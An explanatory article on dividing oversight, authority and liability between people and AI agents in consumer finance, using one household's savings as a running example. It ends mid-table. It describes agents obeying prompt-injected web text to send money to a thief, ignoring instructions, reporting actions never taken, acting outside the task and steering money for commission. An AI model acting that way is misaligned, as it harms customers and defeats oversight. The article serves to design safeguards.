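# Human-agent teaming in consumer finance: how responsibility and oversight should be divided

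## The people, firms and AI agents involved

Human-agent teaming in consumer finance is the sharing of financial work between people and AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking steps, such as moving money, through other systems. Households use agents to pay bills and manage savings. Banks, lenders and advisers use them to prepare loan files, screen payments for fraud and answer customers. In both cases, someone has to decide what the agent may do alone, who checks it and who pays if it goes wrong. People have long faced the same questions when handing money matters to brokers, accountants and relatives. But a program has no assets and no job to lose, so the people and firms around it have to take responsibility for what it does.

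One household serves as the example throughout. A customer has $18,000 in a current account (a checking account, in American usage) that pays 0.1% interest a year. She tells an agent to pay the bills, keep $3,000 in reserve and put the rest where it earns most. The remaining $15,000 earns $15 a year in the current account and would earn $600 at 4%. Those rates are realistic. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) cites an estimate by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, that the average checking account pays roughly 0.1% and the alternatives pay 3.3% to 5%. The problem is also large in Britain, where *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), put the money in low-interest accounts at £300bn. Moving this money takes regular attention more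 than skill, and software can monitor accounts at low cost.

### What makes software an agent

Bank customers can already automate payments with a standing order, which sends a fixed sum to a fixed payee on fixed dates. A standing order to save $500 a month would move the money even if that left the customer short, and would keep using the same savings account after a better one became available.

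A credit-scoring model responds to circumstances only by producing a score or a yes-or-no classification. A person or another program then has to make or refuse the loan. The model is an example of what the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) calls classical machine learning, which learns statistical patterns from past cases with known outcomes, such as old loan applications and whether the borrowers repaid. Such models generally stay fixed between scheduled updates and return the same output for the same inputs, according to *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a study from the US nonprofit FinRegLab.

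A chatbot can answer open-ended questions. If the customer asks where $15,000 would earn the most, it can list accounts and explain the differences. Its wording may vary each time because it samples its output from a range of probable answers. The customer still has to open the account and move the money herself.

An agent carries on from there by working in a loop. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance describes the system breaking a goal into sub-tasks, calling tools (a database, a bank's interface, another model), observing the results and revising its approach. For the household, that could mean reading the balance and the bills due, working out how much to spare, searching for rates, making the transfer, and checking a week later whether a larger bill has changed that amount. Nobody writes out the sequence in advance, which makes agents useful but also hard to test. Quick and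 colleagues warn that checking each component separately may not show how the components will behave together.

People use the term "agentic" to mean different things. Mills complains that they now apply it to older rules-based workflows with little real autonomy. He reserves it for systems that decide how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a person. Quick and colleagues found that some people also use the term for advice chatbots that cannot act at all. Genuine agents also vary in how much they do unprompted. Mills grades this by five roles a human can play, from operator to observer.

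### Agents for customers and agents for firms

The household has a customer's agent, which acts for a consumer in dealings with banks, lenders and merchants. The customer sets the goal and owns the money. A supplier provides the agent and controls its default settings, its fees and the tools it can reach. The underlying model often comes from a separate developer, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which may know nothing about this customer. Her bank holds the current account and carries out the transfers, and a second bank may receive the $15,000. Merchants, such as the electricity company or an online shop, collect what she owes. When she pays by card, a payment network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the merchant's bank to hers and writes rules on which business must cover a disputed charge.

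Regulators supervise banks closely but have less control over suppliers, especially general technology companies. Mills reports that about 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and that few realise the formal routes to redress will not apply.

One company can fill several of these roles. JPMorgan is building its own "Smart Cash" sweep and Charles Schwab is rolling out an assistant named Charley, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*. A bank that supplies its customer's agent also holds her deposits, and it loses cheap funding if the agent moves her money elsewhere. The bank can protect itself without misleading her, simply by leaving other firms' products out of the options it offers, as Quick and colleagues observe of budgeting apps.

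A firm's agent is one that a financial firm uses in its own work. At a lender, it might ask an applicant for missing documents, organise the file, run a scoring model and send out the decision. Depending on the design, staff might make the final decision or only supervise. Quick and colleagues also describe agents that could identify borrowers likely to miss a payment and offer them options beforehand. The customer did not choose this agent or set its goal, and may not know it exists. The firm may have bought it from a vendor, who may have built it on another company's model. That chain can be as long as the one behind the household's agent, but it is clearer where responsibility starts, because Mills expects firms to remain responsible for the services they provide even where they use third-party models or agentic tools.

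### Oversight, accountability and liability

Discussions of AI in finance often fail to distinguish human oversight, accountability and liability. Human oversight is an activity, which includes approval (consenting to one action before it takes effect), review (examining a proposal or decision, with power to change it) and monitoring (watching the agent while it runs, with power to stop it). Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear the consequences if one's conduct fell short. Liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for a loss.

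Hello Digit, an American financial-technology company, offered an automated savings tool that was cruder than a modern agent but did part of the same job. An algorithm moved money from a customer's checking account into an account in the company's name. The company promised that the tool "never transfers more than you can afford" and guaranteed against overdrafts. In August 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer-finance regulator, found in *Hello Digit, LLC* (2022) that the tool routinely caused overdrafts. The company knew about the problem, since it received complaints about overdrafts daily and estimated that 1% to 2% of users suffered them, according to Vixio's *Hello Digit, Goodbye Savings*.

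Oversight failed first. The product's appeal was saving "without thinking about it", so customers were not checking each transfer, and the company did not fix a fault that it had evidence of every day. The CFPB held the company accountable, not the algorithm. It found that the company had deceived its customers and imposed a $2.7 million penalty. The company's liability was a separate and much smaller sum, at least $68,145 in redress, according to the figures in Crowdfund Insider's *CFPB Targets Hello Digital that Allegedly Used a Faulty Algorithm*. A firm can also be liable without being at fault, since US law can require a bank to refund an unauthorised card payment initially even if the bank did nothing wrong.

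Regulators, financial firms and AI vendors disagree about who should be responsible when AI causes harm. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated financial institution, compared with 18% of firms and 16% of vendors. Firms and vendors most often preferred to decide case by case (35% and 39%). In practice, this usually means deciding by contract, and consumers seldom get to negotiate those contracts.

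### Four ways the household's instruction can fail

The customer's instruction is one sentence long, and it leaves room for at least four kinds of trouble. The amounts below are illustrative.

1. While comparing savings rates, the agent opens a web page where a criminal has planted text telling it to send the money to a particular account. The agent obeys, and $15,000 goes to a thief. The name for this attack is prompt injection.
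2. The agent breaches the reserve. It moves $16,500 and leaves $1,500, so a mortgage payment of $1,800 bounces and the customer owes fees.
3. The agent misreads the goal. It takes "where it earns most" literally and picks a one-year fixed deposit at 4.3%. That earns $45 more than the 4% account, but the customer cannot get at the money when her car breaks down.
4. The agent pays every bill, keeps the reserve intact and chooses an easy-access account at 3.6%, because that account pays its supplier a commission. The customer earns $540 where she could have had $600.

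Some of this has already happened with simpler software. According to the CFPB, Hello Digit's customers incurred overdrafts, and the company kept part of the interest that should have gone to them. Quick and colleagues list commission-driven steering, poorly worded instructions and actions beyond what the user asked for among the risks of consumer agents. There is little evidence so far about AI agents themselves. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* relays reports from October 2026 of agents attempting actions customers had not requested, but found no confirmed case of a customer losing money as a result.

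The four cases differ in how easy they are to detect. A bounced bill is obvious, and a simple balance check would have prevented it. A theft is also obvious, though usually after the money has gone. The fixed deposit would pass any check against what the customer said, because she never said she might need the money. The commission is probably the hardest to notice, because nothing has malfunctioned and she has no reason to complain when she is $525 a year better off than before she used the agent.

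### How far agents are in use

Financial firms have adopted agentic AI quickly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 203 financial-technology companies ("fintechs") and 149 traditional institutions. Of these 352 firms, 52% were actively using agentic AI, including 29% that were running pilots and 23% that had moved beyond them. Active use was more common among fintechs (57%) than traditional institutions (45%).

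These figures should be discounted somewhat because participation was voluntary, firms rated themselves, and those keenest on AI were probably more likely to reply. The sample also extends well beyond consumer finance to capital markets and insurance, and 58% of the firms are based in emerging and developing economies, although the share using agents in advanced economies was almost the same, at 51%. People use the word "agentic" loosely, so 52% looks like an upper limit on the share of firms using genuine agents. The deployed share seems more reliable, since the Centre cites a separate survey by the chipmaker NVIDIA in which 21% of institutions had put agents into production.

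The survey also asked 143 AI vendors about the most autonomous product they offer. For 21%, that product only makes recommendations, and for 29% it acts once a person approves. For 26% it acts while a person can intervene, and for 24% it is fully autonomous. Half of the vendors therefore offer something that can act without prior approval, but these figures don't measure how many clients use it that way. Mills judges that most agents in financial firms still have a limited scope and work under human oversight. Regulators have little data of their own to check this against, since only 24% of the authorities that answered the Centre's question collect figures on AI adoption by the firms they supervise.

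Consumers were much further behind, at least in 2025. In *From Information to Delegation*, Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues (2026) examined 1.53 million prompts that 6,304 people in the United States and India had typed into ChatGPT and Gemini between August and October 2025. The researchers split the chat histories into single-topic conversations and trained a classifier to pick out those about money. Of these, they kept the ones that mentioned a financial product or service, which made up about 5% of all conversations in the US and 6% in India. A second classifier labelled each conversation with one or more of twelve purposes, such as comparing products or planning a budget. Every purpose except generating content, such as emails or code, corresponds to a level of authority that the user gives the AI.

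| Level of authority | Example request | US | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | "How does compound interest work?" | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Shape | "Should I refinance?" | 58.6% | 49.7% |
| Act | "Transfer £500 to John via PayPal" | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one conversation can have several labels. Almost all of the "Act" conversations were budgeting and tracking tasks with precise instructions. The category that fits the household rounds to 0.0% in both countries. The researchers' example of this category is "Find the best savings account and move my money".

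The broad pattern is hard to doubt, but the exact size of the "Act" share is less certain. Participants were paid volunteers and mostly young, with 58% of the Americans and 89% of the Indians aged 18 to 34. The classifier that assigned purposes scored about 71 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false labels. Real requests to act were so rare that Bilal and colleagues had to train it partly on artificial ones, which made up 96% of the examples for delegated financial decisions.

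A low share also reflects what the products would do at the time. Quick and colleagues note that OpenAI had trained its ChatGPT Agent, launched in 2025, to refuse bank transfers. A user who wanted the household's service therefore had little reason to ask ChatGPT Agent for it. Mills found that 1 in 5 UK adults were already open to AI making decisions for them. Meta launched its personal assistant Muse about a year after the chat data ends, and within weeks several large US banks had restricted outside agents' use of customers' accounts.

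## Deciding which actions an agent may take alone

In each of the household's four failures, the agent took a step that no one had checked. The customer could tell it to ask her every time, but then it would save her very little work. Someone therefore has to decide which actions the agent may take alone and which need a person. For the first group, the agent has what managers call a decision right, the authority to settle a matter without asking anyone else.

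### From undersea vehicles to five human roles

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people could remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, with a computer doing part of the job. It sets out a ten-level scale of automation. At the lowest level, a person does everything. Around the middle, the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. One level up, the computer tells the person what it will do in time for them to stop it, and goes ahead if they don't. At the highest level, it decides everything and need not report what it did.

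A single scale assigns one level of automation to a whole job. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The household's agent could search for savings rates and work out the spare cash unsupervised, while the customer chooses the account. The three researchers judged a design first by its effect on the people using it, including their workload and whether they grew complacent, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its actions.

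The scheme that Mills uses goes back to a single scale. He took it from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names five levels after the role the user plays. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading the risk of agents that companies build in-house, adopts the same levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. Applied to the household's $15,000, and adapting Mills's examples, the roles look like this:

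| Customer's role | Division of work | Moving the $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | She leads and the agent helps on request | She finds an account and the agent explains its terms |
| Collaborator | Both plan and act, and she can take over | The agent compares accounts, she strikes out two and opens one herself |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for guidance | The agent draws up a switching plan and asks how soon she might need the money |
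| Approver | The agent acts and she signs off key steps | The agent picks an account, prepares the transfer and waits for a yes |
| Observer | The agent acts and she watches | The agent moves the money and records what it did |

The step from consultant to approver matters because, as Feng and colleagues point out, an agent asks a consultant what they want but asks an approver only to confirm an option it has already selected. In the household's third failure, a customer acting as consultant would probably have mentioned that her car was old. As an approver, she would have seen a transfer ready to confirm at 4.3%, which looks attractive, and she might well have agreed to it.

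People use the role names inconsistently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes an earlier one in which the "consultant" is an AI that advises when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the user is the consultant and the agent leads. Mills's summary describes a stage where the AI recommends and the human decides, but his diagram shows the AI leading. A bank whose policy puts an agent "at consultant level" should therefore write down who makes the decision.

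Definitions of the observer role vary too. For Feng and colleagues, an observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch but cannot change the agent's course, so the customer could not raise her reserve to $5,000 next month without shutting the agent down. Mills describes an observer who sets limits in advance and monitors results, which suits a household much better. He also expects accountability to become harder to trace at this end of the spectrum.

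Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that a more capable agent need not be given more of it. They illustrate this with a single agent, using the same model and tools, that handles one research request at all five levels. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can open accounts and send money has far more agency, even if it asks before every step, than one that runs unattended all year but can only read balances. A supplier can therefore make an agent safer by removing tools as well as by adding requests for approval.

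The argument is stronger for lowering an agent's autonomy than for raising it. A developer can make a capable agent ask more often, but choosing a higher level doesn't make an unreliable agent safe to leave alone. In the test that Feng and colleagues propose, an agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and a person then becomes more involved in each round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed, so the test measures competence at least as much as design.

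### Why the level belongs to an action

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certificate would lapse if the agent's model, tools or surroundings changed. One certificate for the whole agent would be too coarse for household finance, because the same agent reads balances, pays the water company and opens accounts, and mistakes in these tasks have very different consequences. The customer can be an observer for the water bill, an approver for the first payment to a new account and a consultant when the agent considers locking her money away. Mills does not expect every use of AI to move along the whole spectrum. In his view, an agent's regulatory significance depends on what it may do, how much it decides and where a human must give approval.

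Firms may find it easier to describe the agent's authority than the person's role. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) uses four levels of authority: assist, recommend, act with approval and act autonomously. A lending agent might retrieve an applicant's credit data, recommend terms, issue terms that someone has approved, or approve, deny and price loans by itself. In wealth management, the levels range from displaying information to rebalancing a customer's investments unprompted. The scheme does not separately account for a customer who supplies preferences, but it makes clear who had the authority to decide, which a lender will need to know when an applicant complains.

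Han is mainly concerned with whether lenders keep enough evidence to verify their decisions. The same model may summarise an applicant's file and refuse the loan, but the lender must be able to explain and reconstruct the refusal later. Han defines the "verifiability gap" as the verification a decision requires minus the verification the firm's retained evidence can provide, with a minimum of zero. In an experiment on credit data, a routine model refresh moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to turn a refusal into an approval. An auditor with only the refreshed model could not have reproduced the original refusal. This can happen even if the lender changes nothing itself, because outside providers update their models on their own schedules. Reproducible decisions can also be poor ones. In another of Han's studies, on real credit applications, a system gave perfectly reproducible results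 although it could no longer distinguish between cases.

A firm should therefore not let an agent make a decision alone if the firm could not reconstruct that decision afterwards, however accurate the agent is. Han also wants firms to renew an agent's authority whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the retained evidence changes materially. Doing this for every action would be a heavy burden, since Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models in less than a year. Firms will probably have to concentrate on the actions that could do the most harm.

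### What should set the level

Mills expects retail finance to sort actions by risk, with more automation for routine, easily reversed tasks and stronger controls where the value is high or the customer's outcome is at stake. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how people and agents should delegate work to each other, lists eleven characteristics of a task, including how critical, uncertain, reversible, verifiable and subjective it is. For consumer finance, these reduce to the size of the loss, whether anyone can undo the action, whether it affects access to a product, how easily someone can check the result, and how reliable the agent is.

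The risk of an action is the loss that would remain after every attempt at recovery, and the amount of money moved is a poor guide to it. If the agent puts $15,000 in the wrong easy-access account in the customer's own name, she can move it back and loses a few days' interest, but if it sends $2,000 to a stranger, she may lose all of it. The loss also includes knock-on costs. When the household's agent breached the reserve, the customer could reverse the transfer, but by then the mortgage payment had bounced and she owed the fees.

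A lender that counted only its own losses would give its agent too much freedom to refuse loans. If the agent wrongly approves a loan, the lender will notice when the repayments stop. If the agent wrongly refuses one, the applicant may lose the chance to buy a home, but that loss won't appear in the lender's accounts.

Who should check a result depends partly on how easy it is to check. A program can check the $3,000 reserve without asking the customer, but whether an extra 0.3% is worth a year without the money depends on her preferences. Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting a task until each part is small and clear enough to verify. The $15,000 transfer would split into calculating the surplus, ranking accounts by rate and deciding how long to tie up the money, and only the last part needs the customer. Splitting the task does not expose a choice driven by commission, because someone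 would notice the missing $60 only by comparing the chosen account with those the agent left out.

Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permission for routine, reversible tasks. High-stakes tasks would need new permission each time, which would last only as long as the task and, where appropriate, require a person's approval. Agents with a weak record would face caps on transaction value. For short, low-stakes tasks with predictable results, these controls can take more effort than the task is worth. An agent can also build up a good record by taking only easy work, a problem they acknowledge, so a record of correctly paid electricity bills is poor evidence that it can choose a pension.

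For the household and for a lender, these factors suggest something like the following levels.

| Action | Loss that may be unrecoverable | Best check | Person's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a usual $20 bill | $20 | Program, against past bills | Observer |
| Move surplus cash to the customer's own easy-access account | Some interest, or fees if a bill bounces | Program, against the reserve | Observer |
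| Send $2,000 to a new account | $2,000 | Customer | Approver |
| Lock $15,000 away for a year | Use of the money | Customer | Consultant |
| Refuse a loan | The applicant's access to credit | Trained staff | Approver at least |

### How reliable the agent is

The agent's reliability is harder to establish, because a model can score well on a test and still perform inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the study measured both how often a model was right on a single try and how often it was right every time across repeated tries and variants. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only 85.8% when every answer had to be right.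 Among the twelve models in the main comparison, the lowest consistency score was 18.6%, yet all twelve could solve at least 98.5% of the families when one success was enough. A supplier that switched to a cheaper model might therefore make its agent much less dependable without any obvious change in what the agent can do.

Consistency matters to a household because the agent repeats the same jobs. If it has a 97% chance of handling each monthly mortgage payment correctly, and errors are independent, its chance of getting through a year without a mistake is 0.97¹², or about 69%.

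The exam exaggerates how often models fail on ordinary questions, because the researchers built it from questions that at least one of five models had failed in four tries. Its scores therefore don't estimate how often an agent will get a bank transfer wrong. Only 3 of its 136 families cover basic arithmetic and money. It also tests single answers, whereas an agent has more steps where it can go wrong and more chances to check its work. Models improved significantly on the exam in the six months before its release, according to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. The pattern of errors may be more useful than the scores. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. An agent that reads a balance from a picture of the bank's website is therefore probably riskier than one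 that receives the figure as data.

The agent's actual work would give a better estimate. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) argues that testers should assess reliability for specified users and conditions of use. Zhao distinguishes this from testing to discover faults, and notes that a representative test may uncover fewer new faults but give better evidence about normal use. Humanity's First Exam is closer to a search for faults. To learn how often its agent mishandles bills, a supplier needs a large sample of ordinary households' bills, most of which will be easy.

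The estimate also has to match the agent's job. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) discusses a study of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, on the Blocksworld planning puzzle. The model's first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. When it judged finished plans, it wrongly rejected only 1 of 55 valid ones but accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones. Newer models are far more capable, but a firm that uses one model to check another still needs to measure the checker separately, because a checker that seldom rejects valid plans may still miss most of the errors.

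### A simple rule for when to ask

The following rule is an illustration with invented numbers. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the unrecoverable loss if it is, d the chance that the person catches the error when asked, and c the cost of asking, mostly the person's time.

If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks first, the person catches a share d of the errors, so the expected loss falls to p × L × (1 − d), but the request costs c. Asking is worthwhile when it prevents more loss than it costs:

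p × L × d > c

Suppose the agent is about to send $2,000 to a new savings account, and the money could not be recovered if the account details were wrong. With p at 1% and d at 60%, asking prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × $2,000 × 0.6, or $12. If the request takes two minutes and the customer values her time at $30 an hour, asking costs $1, so the agent should ask. For a $20 bill with the same p and d, asking prevents an expected loss of only 12 cents, so the agent should pay the bill and tell her afterwards. Asking breaks even at a potential loss of about $167, or $1 / (0.01 × 0.6).

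Now suppose the customer taps "yes" out of habit and catches only 10% of errors. The benefit of asking about the $2,000 transfer drops to $2, and the break-even loss rises to $1,000. This higher threshold doesn't make it safe for the agent to send up to $1,000 by itself. The agent makes as many errors as before, and the expected loss that remains after asking about the $2,000 transfer has risen from $8 to $18. When the customer catches few errors, approval offers little protection and the customer needs something else, such as a cap on payments, a day's delay before money leaves or a program that checks the payee's name.

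The agent's requests can lower d. Besides wasting two minutes, a question about every $20 bill may lead the customer to approve the next $2,000 transfer without reading it. Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of the approver role. Staff can do this too, and Mills warns that their oversight weakens when they have too many cases, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model.

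### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the person never stops a correct action. In practice the customer may refuse a good transfer because she does not recognise the new bank's name. If she wrongly refuses a share f of correct actions, and each of them is worth B to her, the condition becomes:

p × L × d > c + (1 − p) × f × B

Moving $2,000 from an account paying 0.1% to one paying 4% earns a customer an extra $78 a year. If she wrongly refuses 2% of such transfers, the cost of asking her rises from $1 to about $2.54. The request is still easily justified if she catches 60% of errors, which is worth $12, but not if she catches only 10%, which is worth $2. Waiting a day for her answer costs about 21 cents in interest on this transfer, but could mean a late fee on a mortgage payment due tonight.

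Averages also hide rare, large losses. Suppose one transfer in 100,000 loses the customer all $15,000. With d at 60%, asking is worth 9 cents per transfer, so under the rule the agent would go ahead without asking. But she has $18,000 in the bank and cannot spread that loss over 100,000 transfers. A supplier with millions of customers can, so it may accept fewer requests than its customers would want. The supplier's average could also be misleading, because a fault in a shared model might affect many customers on the same day.

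Suppliers can't easily show that such failures are as rare as they believe. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, a supplier would need to observe about 300,000 transfers without a failure. Criminals also choose their targets, and an agent that can send $15,000 alone is worth more effort to attack than one that can send $20, so p may rise with L. Zhao keeps security separate from reliability, and past transfers in which nobody attacked the agent are weak evidence of what would happen if someone did. A fixed cap on payments to new accounts limits the damage from both accidents and attacks, even where the rule would let the agent act alone.

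Some requirements apply regardless of cost. A lender that refuses a loan has to explain why, as Han notes, even if the explanation costs more than the errors it would reveal. The same is true of a customer's prohibitions. If she has told the agent never to borrow in her name, it has no authority to take out a loan, even one that would save her $200.

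## Turning a customer's goal into limits an agent must obey

A ban on borrowing protects the customer only if something stops the agent when it tries to borrow. If the ban is just a line in the agent's instructions, the AI model will usually follow it, but may miss it or follow other text it has read instead. A mandate defines the agent's authority more precisely by recording its goal, permitted actions, limits and duration, and how the customer can withdraw it. An ordinary program can then check each proposed payment against that record before any money moves.

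The household's instruction, "Pay the bills, keep $3,000 in reserve and put the rest where it earns most," doesn't name the payees or give an end date. It also leaves open whether a bill may draw on the reserve and how quickly the customer must be able to reach her savings. If she doesn't specify these details, the agent will act on the supplier's default settings or the model's inference.

### How agents depart from what people expect

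In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong when people delegate, using 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents. They looked for cases where an agent had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect, excluding service outages and problems that were too hard for the agent. They first listed failure types from 120 posts, then used a language model to search for types they had missed, and ended with 23. A classifier then found 6,623 reported failures in 4,367 posts. In a check against human readers, about 95% of the failures it flagged were genuine, but it found only about two-thirds of those present.

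These are some of the commonest types, with household equivalents added:

| Failure | Share of reports | In the household |
|---|---|---|
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | The agent compares rates all night and runs up charges |
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | 13.0% | It breaches the $3,000 reserve |
| Departing from the agreed plan | 11.5% | It opens a different account from the one she chose |
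| Reporting actions it never took | 10.3% | It tells her the mortgage is paid when it isn't |
| Acting outside the task | 7.5% | It cancels her insurance to free up cash |
| Taking a serious step without asking | 4.2% | It locks up $15,000 for a year |

These percentages are shares of complaints, so a supplier can't use them to estimate how often agents fail. Mittal and colleagues therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read short scenarios of five failure types and reported which ones they had encountered. The number of Reddit complaints about a failure type was almost uncorrelated with the number of participants who had encountered it (the rank correlation was 0.03).

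Participants also expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice (rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 types). They rated an agent bypassing a security control among the most severe, at 4.24 out of 5. These are opinions about written scenarios, and 77% of the participants worked in software engineering or research. Most of the Reddit evidence also concerns coding, where users can often restore an earlier version of their files, but a household can't undo a payment to a stranger the same way.

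Participants who had experienced a failure most often proposed rewriting the agent's instructions as a long-term fix. That seems a weak remedy, because one of the most common complaints is that agents ignore explicit instructions. When an agent had overstepped its authority, participants more often proposed changing its permissions, which works better because an agent without the power to make payments can't misuse it.

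### Disclosure, translation and execution errors

Some errors arise before the agent acts. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) examines a client who instructs a wealth manager, who then instructs an AI system. The client may leave out a debt. The manager may leave out part of what the client said and will add their own terms, such as staff costs. The AI has only the information it receives. In household finance, the supplier takes the manager's place, because it turns the customer's stated goal into settings and has its own income to protect.

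To locate the source of a bad recommendation, Kurz and colleagues compare four choices: the best one given complete information (a⁰), the best one given what the client disclosed (aᴰ), the best one under the specification the manager wrote (aᵀ), and the one the AI made (aˣ). F is a choice's value under the client's original mandate, given complete information.

F(a⁰) − F(aˣ) = [F(a⁰) − F(aᴰ)] + [F(aᴰ) − F(aᵀ)] + [F(aᵀ) − F(aˣ)]

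The brackets are the losses from disclosure, translation and execution. The middle terms cancel, so the equation is true by construction. It is meant to show who needs to fix each loss.

Suppose that losing access to the $15,000 for a year would cost the customer $200 on average, because she would have to borrow for car repairs. All figures here are invented.

- With complete information, the best choice is the easy-access account at 4%, worth $600.
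- She doesn't mention the car, so the best choice appears to be a fixed deposit at 4.3%. It earns $645 but is worth only $445 to her, a disclosure loss of $155.
- The supplier's settings allow only accounts that pay it commission. The best of these is a fixed deposit at 4.1%, worth $415 to her, so translation costs another $30.
- The agent misreads a rate and picks a fixed deposit at 3.9%, worth $385. Execution costs a further $30.

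The total loss is $215, but a test of whether the agent follows its settings would detect only the last $30. A more capable model wouldn't recover the first $155. Kurz and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee the best choice for two clients who look identical to the system but are suited to different portfolios. Here, a neighbour with a new car and plenty of other savings could have typed the same sentence as the customer.

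Their simulation uses an optimiser that follows its specification perfectly, which removes execution errors. The researchers invented four clients: one had sold a business, one was living off retirement savings, one owed money in a foreign currency and one held too much of a single investment. Each client appeared in two versions with different debts, and the system chose a portfolio and a level of service for each version, making eight decisions in all. The researchers used real exchange rates and government bond yields, but made up the growth scenarios and the clients' preferences.

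When the researchers left out the clients' debts, two of the eight recommendations provided too little ready cash. Leaving out the manager's costs and staffing limits produced two recommendations that needed more supervision than the manager could supply. When they cut the weight on the client's interests to 0.35, four recommendations changed, but all four stayed within the original limits, so checking those limits would not have revealed that the system now favoured the manager.

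A supplier's promise to give its customer's interests a 90% weight gives the customer little assurance unless the supplier also states the units. The system maximises λ × client value + (1 − λ) × manager value, and λ was 0.90 for the retired client. But the researchers measured the two values on different scales, so a euro for the manager counted as much as €1.11 for the client. The system picked a service that, on the forecast measure, left the client €1,190 worse off than the best available choice, and that earned the manager €3,062 more.

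### A mandate for the household

A supplier can reduce disclosure errors by asking about what the customer left out. A legal alert on Mondaq gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight matching every stated preference but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. Nobody can list every unstated condition, and a supplier that tried to ask about them all would drive customers away.

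Kurz and colleagues' rule is to ask a question only if one of its possible answers could improve the choice by more than a set amount. "How soon might you need the money?" passes that test for the household because the answer determines whether to choose a fixed deposit or an easy-access account. The rule can exclude questions that matter only in combination. In one constructed case, two answers changed the choice together but not separately.

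After a few such questions, the household's mandate might look like this:

| Part | Rule | Source of the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Person and agent | This customer, whose identity her bank has confirmed, and one named agent with its own signing key | Bank login and the agent's key |
| Goal | Pay bills on time and earn the most interest on cash she can reach within one business day | No single check |
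| Bills | Five named companies; no bill above 120% of that company's highest in the past year; $4,000 a month in total | Payee details and payment history |
| Savings | Accounts in her own name at an insured bank, with withdrawal within one business day and no exit fee; a rate within 0.2 percentage points of the best available | Receiving bank's records, account terms and an independent rate list |
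| Reserve | Every transfer to savings must leave at least $3,000 in the current account; bills may draw on the reserve | Live balance |
| Ask first | The first payment to any new payee or account | Payee list |
| Never | Borrow, invest, use an overdraft or agree to a fixed term | Type of action |
| Information | Send account details only to her bank and approved payees | Outgoing messages |
| Duration | 90 days | Clock |
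| Withdrawal | One button, which stops every payment not yet sent | Current status of the mandate |

The last column matters because the check is worthless if its facts come from the agent. The agent should not hold the customer's bank password or be able to edit the mandate. It submits a proposed payment to a separate program, which has access to the account, looks up the facts and sends or refuses the payment.

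This mandate stops the theft because the thief's account is not in the customer's name. It protects the reserve because the program checks how much each transfer would leave in the current account. It rules out the one-year deposit only because the supplier asked how soon she might need the money.

The mandate is less effective against the account that pays commission. The program rejects that account at 3.6%, which is 0.4 points below the best rate, but it would accept one at 3.85%, which would cost her $22.50 a year in lost interest. The rule limits this kind of loss to $30 a year on $15,000, provided that the supplier does not write the rate list.

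### Why an approval can lapse

The program also has to run its checks just before the transfer, using the current balance. Suppose the agent proposes on Monday to move $15,000 and the customer approves. On Tuesday a $1,800 mortgage payment leaves the account, reducing the balance to $16,200. Moving $15,000 would now leave $1,200 and breach the $3,000 reserve, so the agent may move only $13,200.

Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt (2026), in *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking*, set out a formal model for a bank whose AI system proposes payments. They describe each act with five items:

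a = (u, d, o, b, v)

Here u identifies the request, d the type of decision, o the object, b the affected party and v the amount. For the household's transfer, these could be request 41, a savings transfer, the new savings account, the customer and $15,000. The bank may release the payment only if it meets all nine of the following conditions when the bank commits to it:

| Condition | What must be true |
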